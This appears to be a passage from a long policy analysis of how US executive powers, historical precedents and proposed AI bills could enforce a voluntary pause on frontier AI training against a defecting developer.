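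For enforcing a pause, the order's main limitation is that it did not restrict training. Anthropic could keep developing new models with staff who were not foreign nationals. If Commerce sent D the same letter, D could still finish its training run. Suppose it finished on day 90 but could not release the model until the pause ended on day 182. Its rivals would only then be restarting their own training, so D would still have a finished model months before they did. D could also use the model in its own research while it waited.

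The part of the letter about foreign employees comes closer to affecting the training run. It has a firmer legal basis than the ban on foreign customers, because giving a foreign engineer a model's weights probably counts as an export under the existing rules. Losing those engineers overnight would disrupt D's work. But permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the rules, and a large run already under way may need only a small team. Commerce would have more power over D if D rented chips abroad, because it could then treat sending the half-trained model to a foreign data center as an export.

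### The order that disclaimed licensing

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Under section 3, national security agencies were to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the system and give the government early access to it.

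An executive order directs federal officials and cannot by itself create a crime. A developer that declined to join the system would therefore break no law, and D could finish its run without breaching the order. The system also covers the period before a model's release, when the training that a pause was meant to prevent may already be over.

In practice, companies had reason to treat requests under the system as not purely voluntary. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as an involuntary approval system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* took a similar view. The administration reportedly completed the system's details in August but did not publish them. According to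 Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models they covered.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States.

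An American company training a model in Texas doesn't obviously present a foreign threat. Officials could argue that foreign spies will steal the model, or that D's foreign investors give foreigners an interest in its property. Those arguments would better support a ban on particular foreign dealings than an order to stop domestic work. The statute also forbids controls on "informational materials", and D could claim that this exception covers a model and its answers. The customer who sued over the June order made the same argument.

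In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 Act did not authorize Trump's emergency tariffs. The ruling left in place the president's express power to block foreign transactions. But it makes a broad reading of the Act riskier, and the president would need a very broad reading to use a sanctions law to halt research inside an American company. The president could still use the Act to stop a foreign investor from financing D's run or a foreign cloud company from supplying it.

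Suppose that officials decide to act on day 45. These are rough estimates of what each power could achieve, assuming that Titles I and VII are still in force:

| Order | What it could make D do | Earliest effect | Maximum criminal penalty | D's best argument in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title I priority order | Serve the government before other customers | Days to weeks | One year in prison; $10,000, or perhaps twice the gain | The purchase is a pretext for stopping the run |
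| Title I allocation directive | Stop using its chips for the run | Days if officials prepared it in advance, otherwise weeks | Same as above | Congress authorized the distribution of resources, not a ban on research |
| Title VII reporting order | Disclose the run | Weeks | One year in prison and $10,000 | The government is asking for more than it needs |
| Export-control letter | Keep the model from foreign users and staff | The same day | 20 years in prison and $1 million | Remote access is not an export |
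| Emergency economic order | End specified foreign dealings | Days | 20 years in prison and $1 million | The threat is domestic |

The export-control letter is the fastest order, but only the allocation directive might stop the training run itself. A judge could suspend that directive within days, which would let D keep training. Even if D lost the case some months later, the run might already have ended.

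### How voluntary investment limits became mandatory in 1968

The United States has turned voluntary limits on companies into compulsory ones before. In the 1960s more dollars were leaving the country than coming in, and foreign governments could exchange theirs for American gold. In February 1965 President Lyndon Johnson asked businesses to help reduce the outflow. The Commerce Department wrote to several hundred large companies, whose chief executives set their own targets and reported their results. For 1966 the department added a ceiling on direct investment, the money companies put into their foreign subsidiaries and factories, and it lowered the ceiling for 1967. A company that missed its target faced no legal penalty.

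Direct investment outflows rose from roughly $2.3 billion in 1964 to $3.5 billion in 1965, the voluntary program's first year, before leveling off. In November 1967, Britain devalued the pound, which led investors to doubt the dollar and buy gold. Johnson estimated the year's payments deficit at $3.5 billion to $4 billion and wanted to cut it by $1 billion through tighter limits on direct investment. He acknowledged that businesses had cooperated, but he abandoned the voluntary approach because he concluded that no voluntary program could achieve a cut that large.

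On January 1, 1968, Johnson signed Executive Order 11387, which took effect the same day so that companies had no chance to rush money abroad. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and on a national emergency Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War. The Commerce Department set up an Office of Foreign Direct Investments to run the program.

The office calculated most companies' ceilings from their average investment in 1965 and 1966. Companies could invest up to 110% of that average in developing countries and 65% in a group of countries that included Britain, Canada and Japan. They could send no new capital to most of continental Western Europe and could reinvest only limited earnings there. They also had to bring home part of their foreign profits and reduce their bank balances abroad. They filed regular reports and could apply for exemptions. A willful violation carried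 up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The controls lasted until 1974. Companies adapted by borrowing abroad, which the rules allowed. American businesses sold about $2 billion of bonds to foreign investors in 1968, several times the 1967 total. This let them keep building foreign factories while sending fewer dollars out of the country, which suited Johnson because he was trying to protect the dollar. A similar substitution would defeat the purpose of an AI pause. If an order covered only chips in American data centers, for example, D could move its run overseas.

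The choice of base years also penalized companies that had cooperated. One that had held back its investment in 1965 and 1966 received a lower compulsory ceiling than one that had ignored Johnson's request. In 1969 the office added an alternative ceiling based on earnings. An order issued after a failed AI pause could repeat the mistake if it based each company's training limit on its recent computing use, because D's forbidden run would count toward its limit while the other four companies would have little or nothing to count.

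Johnson treated banks differently. The Federal Reserve was already running a separate program of voluntary limits on foreign lending, and the 1968 order authorized it to make those limits compulsory if necessary, but it never did. Banks as a group largely stayed within the voluntary limits, which suggests that a threat can support voluntary restraint when a regulator already has the power to carry it out. But banks had other reasons to cooperate, since they dealt with the Federal Reserve constantly and would not have gained a permanent lead by making a few extra loans.

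A president could not easily repeat the 1968 order. In 1977 Congress limited the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and passed the narrower emergency law that now governs in peacetime. The 1968 order also dealt with money crossing borders, so it would be a weak precedent for stopping AI work inside the country.

### Whether the threat of an order helps

Whether the threat of an order would encourage companies to sign depends largely on who could receive one. Suppose D sees a 10% chance that officials will turn a voluntary six-month pause into a compulsory year, which would cost D $5 billion. If only signatories face that risk, it adds $500 million to the expected cost of signing, and D might refuse. If officials could issue the same order to every developer, D would face the risk whether or not it signed, and signing would give it some influence over the terms.

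The powers in Title I and export law apply whether or not a company has signed a pause, but the government could use them more easily against signatories. Unlike developers that stayed out, signatories would have registered their training runs, opened their records to inspection and accepted an official finding that the work threatened national security. Officials could reduce this difference by requiring all frontier developers to report large training runs before asking any of them to sign.

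Anthropic's two disputes with the government show that a company's compliance depends heavily on what the government demands. In February the company refused to give up restrictions it regarded as fundamental, even under the threat of Title I. In June it complied at once with an order that was already in force, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited release without being ordered to. The second demand was easier for both companies to accept because it delayed sales of a finished product by only weeks. Stopping a run worth $10 billion would be a much larger sacrifice, so D might prefer to fight the order in court.

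The June order could also make companies more reluctant to sign. The department gave no public explanation of why it had singled out Anthropic, and Just Security reports speculation that the company was a political target. A developer on bad terms with the administration would hesitate to hand its training records to the same officials. Rasser complains that the government has no proportionate remedies and relies on emergency controls and private pressure. Companies that expect every dispute to end in a shutdown have good reason not to sign.

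A narrower threat would probably work better. Before the pause began, Commerce could draft an allocation directive that applied only to a company the panel had found in breach, covered only the restricted run and expired when the pause ended. Companies could then estimate the risk of signing, and officials would not have to start drafting on day 45. The government would still need to persuade a court that the directive was lawful.

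Lawful withdrawal is harder to handle. Unlike the contract remedies, a Title I order could still stop D's run after D left the agreement, because that power does not depend on a breach. But if officials announced that any company leaving the pause would receive an order, the right to leave would mean very little, and companies would know this before signing. D could also argue that the agreement had never been voluntary. To preserve the right to leave, officials would have to show that the training itself was dangerous, and then they would have no good reason to stop D while letting a developer that never signed continue.

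The threat also has to come from an administration that wants the pause to last. Trump has said the government will not limit AI development, so D could reasonably doubt that he would order D to stop. Companies might take the threat more seriously from a later president, but a later president could also use the same powers to end the pause or to compel companies to build what they had agreed not to build.

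## Licensing and other new laws

Unlike the existing executive powers, a statute written for AI training could settle in advance whether officials may stop Firm D's run. D would owe its duty to the government instead of to A, B, C and E, so leaving the agreement would not free it to train. Obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, so the companies would need an antitrust exemption only if they went further than the law required, for instance by agreeing to pause for an extra three months.

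### Who has to act first

A statute could restrict training in several ways:

- Licensing makes specified training unlawful without a permit. D has to apply, and it stays idle while the agency considers the application.
- A statutory waiting period lets a company do the work, but only after a set time. Nobody has to decide whether the work is dangerous.
- A power to block lets a company train until an official orders it to stop. The government has to find the run and justify the order, so delay helps D.
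- A law can also make an industry agreement binding. Developers propose the terms, and the government extends them to the whole industry, including companies that refused to sign or have left.

A licensing law would make D's secret run illegal from day 0, and a court could punish all 45 days of it. If officials instead had a power to block training, those 45 days would be legal. D could train until an official served an order, obey at once, and keep its progress without paying anything.

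American merger law already uses a waiting period. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before closing. A company that closes early owes up to about $53,000 a day, even if the merger was harmless. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for taking control too soon. An AI law could copy this method, but the fines would need to be much larger.

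### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for stopping a training run is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others introduced in July. The stand-alone bill is drawn from the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan had released that act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

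Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. If officials moved quickly after day 45, the procedure could run as follows:

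1. On day 47 the Secretary serves a provisional order on D, which takes effect immediately. D would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. By day 57 D can ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. By day 92 the provisional order expires, unless the Secretary has made a full written finding and issued a final order.
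4. On day 182 the final order expires after 90 days, just as the pause ends. The Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding.

Courts generally could not review the provisional order until a final order replaced it. This would remove the main weakness of an allocation directive under Title I, which is that a judge might suspend it within days. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped D break it, such as a cloud provider. It would cover later versions of D's half-trained model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so D could not evade the order by renaming the run.

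The order depends on how dangerous the model is, and breaking a pause is not a ground for issuing the order. If the five firms had paused as a precaution, Commerce might agree that D broke its commitment and still have no basis for acting. The bill also uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53, and D's run would not reach that threshold until about day 29. Until then, D could argue that it had no frontier model to suspend, unless it was building on an earlier one.

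Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a court counted one violation a day and D ignored the order from day 47 to day 182, the maximum would be $1.35 billion, much less than a $10 billion gain. Criminal penalties would probably worry D's executives more. A willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation.

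Other parts of the bill would help expose a secret run. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time, more than the published terms for embedded evaluators allow. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The five firms could write the pause into their frameworks so that breaking it would risk these fines. But D could avoid them by rewriting its framework and publishing a justification within 30 days, so the fines would deter a secret breach better than an open one.

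The bill would also limit enforcers' options. According to Trahan's summary, section 8 would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials would have to give some other reason for using an export-control letter or a Title I order against D.

The House referred HB9925 to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

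### Anthropic's draft and the Sanders–Casar ban

Anthropic circulated a weaker draft among lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. Commerce would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The threshold for harm is about the same as in the FRONTIER Act. But Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not stopping the model.

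A judge can act within days in an emergency, so enforcement under the draft would not necessarily be slow. Commerce would still need to prepare a detailed technical case against D while D trained. No other federal agency could suspend the model, and Hashim reports that state legislatures and courts could not do so on catastrophic-risk grounds either. If the judge refused, an enforcer would have few other options. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

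Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. People who violated the pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business.

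During that pause, D's run would probably be a crime from its first day. Nobody would have to show that the model was dangerous, and D could not withdraw. But officials who might hesitate to take a $7.5 billion deposit from a company that supplies the military would hesitate even more to dissolve it. The bill's definition of superintelligence also includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some current models arguably do that, so prosecutors and developers would first dispute what the ban covers.

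Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. That Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control both houses afterwards, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, but a bill will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also proposed a frontier AI framework. It is not law, so an enforcer cannot use it against D yet. Londono (2026) argued in October that any federal framework should override state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

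### The waiting period

On November 30 Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, though he still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh says two of them together come close to a "license to train". Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, and a developer could not cross a threshold without safety and security measures to match. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this would not require an imminent danger, so D's run could be unlawful just because D had not met the safety conditions. But the principles are only an outline, and no one could enforce them until Congress made them law.

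The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one would reduce what D gained from finishing early, though it would not stop D's run. Suppose D completes its model on day 90 and the model doubles the speed of D's research. By day 182, when the others restart, D would have made an extra 92 days' worth of progress. A 60-day wait would cut that to 32 days and a 90-day wait to two. D could still sell the model during the wait, so a waiting period would work better alongside a limit on training than in place of one.

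Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version lasting 14 days, which in this example would leave D with 78 extra days of progress. During the wait, Anthropic will not use a new frontier-advancing model for research to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. It supposes that runaway self-improvement would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six 90-day waits would add about a year and a half.

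Anthropic also postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Either company can reverse these steps at any time.

### What state laws already penalize

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to file a required report and making a false statement.

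Neither law limits training or lets an official stop a training run. They could penalize D for false assurances if it had written the pause into its framework, but a penalty of a few million dollars would hardly affect its decision. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override much of these laws. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that states must be free to respond as they see fit. The other signatories benefit from state power because a state could act against D when the federal government would not.

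| Law or proposal | What an enforcer could do to D | Earliest effect | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend the run if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The day officials serve an order, perhaps day 47 | $10 million per violation per day; ten years in prison if willful | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask a judge to block the model | Days to weeks after Commerce has a case ready | Contempt of court | Draft; Anthropic has promised changes |
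| Amodei's principles | Block the run, or delay use of the finished model in research | Day 0 if training needed prior clearance | For Congress to set | Outline |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Prosecute D for training at all | Day 0 | 20 years in prison; loss of the company | Introduced; long odds |
| California's SB 53 | Fine D for false statements or breaking its own framework | After a lawsuit | $1 million per violation | In force |
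| New York's RAISE Act | Fine D for false statements or missing reports | After a lawsuit | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Farm orders that bind a whole trade

None of these proposals would enforce the agreement that the five firms signed. Congress has passed laws that enforce such agreements in other industries, and the best surviving example is the Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937.

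Under that Act, the Secretary of Agriculture can sign a marketing agreement with handlers, the companies that pack and sell a crop. The agreement binds only the handlers that sign it. The Act exempts the agreement from antitrust law and lets federal courts restrain anyone who violates it. Section 708, by contrast, gives the government no way to enforce an agreement against its members.

The Secretary can also issue a marketing order, which binds every handler in the region, but must first hold a hearing. Normally, handlers of at least half the crop must have signed a matching agreement, and two-thirds of the growers, counted by number or by volume, must approve. If the handlers refuse to sign, the Secretary can still issue the order when the growers approve and there is no other practical way to protect them.

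A handler cannot withdraw from an agricultural marketing order by giving notice, but the Secretary of Agriculture must end the order for everyone if a majority of growers, producing more than half the crop, want it to end. An AI law could use a similar rule based on shares of frontier computing power. If the five firms had equal shares, A, B, C and E would together hold 80% and could keep an order in force over D's objection.

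*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) shows the force of these orders and one of their limits. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to set aside part of their raisin crop for the government, as a marketing order required. Officials demanded the value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty of about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes because the government could not take raisins without paying for them. But it distinguished taking a crop from limiting how much a grower may sell, even if both cost the grower the same amount. By that reasoning, Congress would take less legal risk by forbidding D to train than by making it surrender its half-trained model, because D might claim compensation for the model.

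### The industry codes of 1933

During the Depression, the National Industrial Recovery Act gave industries much more freedom to write their own rules. It let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" covering wages, prices and trade practices. The president could approve a code if he found that the association represented its industry and that the code did not promote monopoly. An approved code bound every company in the industry, and companies that followed it were exempt from the antitrust laws.

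A company that violated a code could be fined up to $500 a day, and courts could order it to comply. The president could also require licenses in an industry suffering from destructive price or wage cutting. Managers of a company that operated without a license could face six months in prison. President Franklin Roosevelt approved more than 500 codes but never used the licensing power, which expired after a year.

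The Supreme Court struck down the codes in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935). The Schechter brothers ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, and a jury had convicted them of breaking the poultry code, partly by letting customers choose individual chickens. The Court unanimously threw out the convictions. One reason was that Congress had never defined fair competition, so the president could turn almost anything an industry proposed into law. The other was that the brothers' local sales were beyond federal power, but this would matter little for AI companies that sell nationwide.

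A law requiring frontier developers to obey whatever pause they negotiate would repeat the mistake. Congress would have to state the purpose of the pause, specify the work it could cover, and limit its length. An agency would then have to make its own decision on the developers' proposal.

### Keeping the power in public hands

Courts are especially suspicious of laws that give companies power over their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours for the whole industry and wages in each district. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies could use the power against their rivals. An AI law that let A, B, C and E order D to stop would have the same defect.

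Industry can still propose rules and vote on whether they take effect. The Court upheld a milk marketing order in *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939), although the order needed the approval of milk producers. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a new coal law that let industry boards propose minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. That law also taxed producers outside the coal code at 19.5% of their sales. Congress could likewise discourage companies from leaving a pause by taxing any restricted training they do outside it, without forbidding that training.

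The panel that judges D's conduct raises the same issue. It is an arbitrator as long as it applies a private contract, but if its finding triggers a public penalty, an official must be able to review the finding before the penalty takes effect. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision, from expelling a firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would have put the firm out of business. An AI law should therefore give an agency a few days to adopt or reject the panel's finding.

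### Objections to mandatory rules

Many opponents expect the leading companies to shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Sacks's complaint about a "DMV for AI" is one example of this objection. *Scientific American* reported that skeptics see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while the company races to build it. *National Review* discussed the issue after Amodei's latest essay, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

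The FRONTIER Act would spare small newcomers its heaviest continuing duties, which fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensing would be harder on newcomers, since every applicant would need lawyers and safety staff before its first large training run. Anthropic's draft also suggests that a company may use its influence to weaken an enforcer. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's fear of a hostile administration as much as its commercial interests.

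Agencies can also be slow or wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to judge difficult tradeoffs, and that a technology's effects may become clear only when it is too late to manage them easily. He also notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. A training license that took even one year to get would in effect be a ban. Congress could avoid this by treating an application as approved unless the agency objected within, say, 30 days. The license would then resemble the merger waiting period, but an overworked agency might let a dangerous training run through.

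A mistaken provisional order would also be expensive. On the earlier figures, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 45 days would cost $216 million, and the developer would normally be unable to appeal to a court during that time. This is a serious objection to the FRONTIER Act. The best reply is that the government must prove its case at a hearing within weeks. A shorter provisional order, perhaps of 14 days, would reduce the harm without giving D long enough to finish.

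The hardest objection is that an administration able to stop a training run could also threaten to stop one unless the company does something else it wants. Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department make that easy to imagine. Amodei proposes protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. But without a new law, officials would keep their existing powers, one of which they used in June without giving public reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, time limits and notice to Congress within three days. A well-written statute could therefore leave officials less room for abuse than they have now, although these safeguards would help little if Congress and the courts were unwilling to use them.

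### A law that waits for a defection

Congress could also pass a mandatory pause in advance and suspend it for as long as the five firms kept to their voluntary one. If an agency found that one of them had resumed the restricted work or left the agreement, the mandatory pause would begin.

Laws of this kind date back to at least 1890. The Tariff Act of that year let certain goods, including sugar and coffee, enter the country duty-free, but told the president to impose duties on those goods when they came from countries that he found were treating American exports unfairly. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Field v. Clark* (1892) because Congress had fixed the duties itself and left the president to determine whether the triggering facts had occurred. A finding that D had started a banned run would be easier to make than many trade findings, since D's computer logs could show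 whether it had.

Trade law also has a modern version that covers agreements between the government and private companies. When American producers accuse foreign exporters of selling at unfairly low prices, the Commerce Department can suspend its investigation if the exporters agree to change their prices. If it later finds that they violated the agreement, it must resume the investigation or, if the investigation is already complete, impose duties at once. Mexican tomato growers sold under a series of these agreements from 1996. Commerce finished its investigation in 2019 but kept the duties suspended under a new agreement. It ended that agreement in July 2025 and imposed duties of about 17%.

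An AI law could likewise have the agency do the slow work first. Before the pause began, the agency would hold a hearing, define the restricted runs, decide whether they were dangerous enough to prohibit, and publish an order that stayed suspended. On day 45 it would only have to decide whether D had broken the pause. The law could then work as follows:

1. The panel, the evaluators or another signatory reports D to the agency.
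2. Within three days the agency can order D to halt the disputed run while it examines the logs.
3. The agency adopts or rejects the panel's finding within five days of receiving it, and gives written reasons.
4. If it adopts the finding, the ban takes effect for every frontier developer until the date on which the voluntary pause would have ended.
5. D can appeal to a court on an expedited schedule but must stay idle in the meantime.

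In the secret version of D's breach, an interim order could stop the run on day 48. The panel would reach its finding on day 61, and the ban would begin by day 66. D would still have gained 48 days of training. To punish D for that training, the statute would have to require all developers to register large runs from the start and impose a heavy fine for each day of unregistered training. At $160 million a day, 48 days would cost D about $7.7 billion, roughly the deposit that would deter it if it had an 80% chance of being caught and kept half its gain. Officials could stop the run without a jury, but they would have to seek the fine in court and might need a jury for that.

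If D announced its run on day 0, there would be little to investigate, and an interim order could follow within three days. A lawful withdrawal would be even easier to handle because D's letter would trigger the ban, and with a 15-day notice period the ban could begin before D was free to start. No contract, deposit or consent decree signed under the existing rules clearly achieves that.

A general law passed in advance would also comply with the Constitution's bans on retroactive criminal laws and on laws that single out a company, such as D, for punishment.

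The ban would need a fixed end date, because otherwise one company's defection could leave its rivals under it indefinitely. Congress would also have to guard against the agency declining to make a finding. Congress could let the other signatories sue to force a decision, or let the panel's finding stand unless the agency rejected it in writing by the deadline.

Such a pause would not be fully voluntary, and Congress would do better to admit this than to rely on the word "voluntary", as section 708 does. The companies could still negotiate the pause's terms and choose its evaluators, but they could not end it alone.
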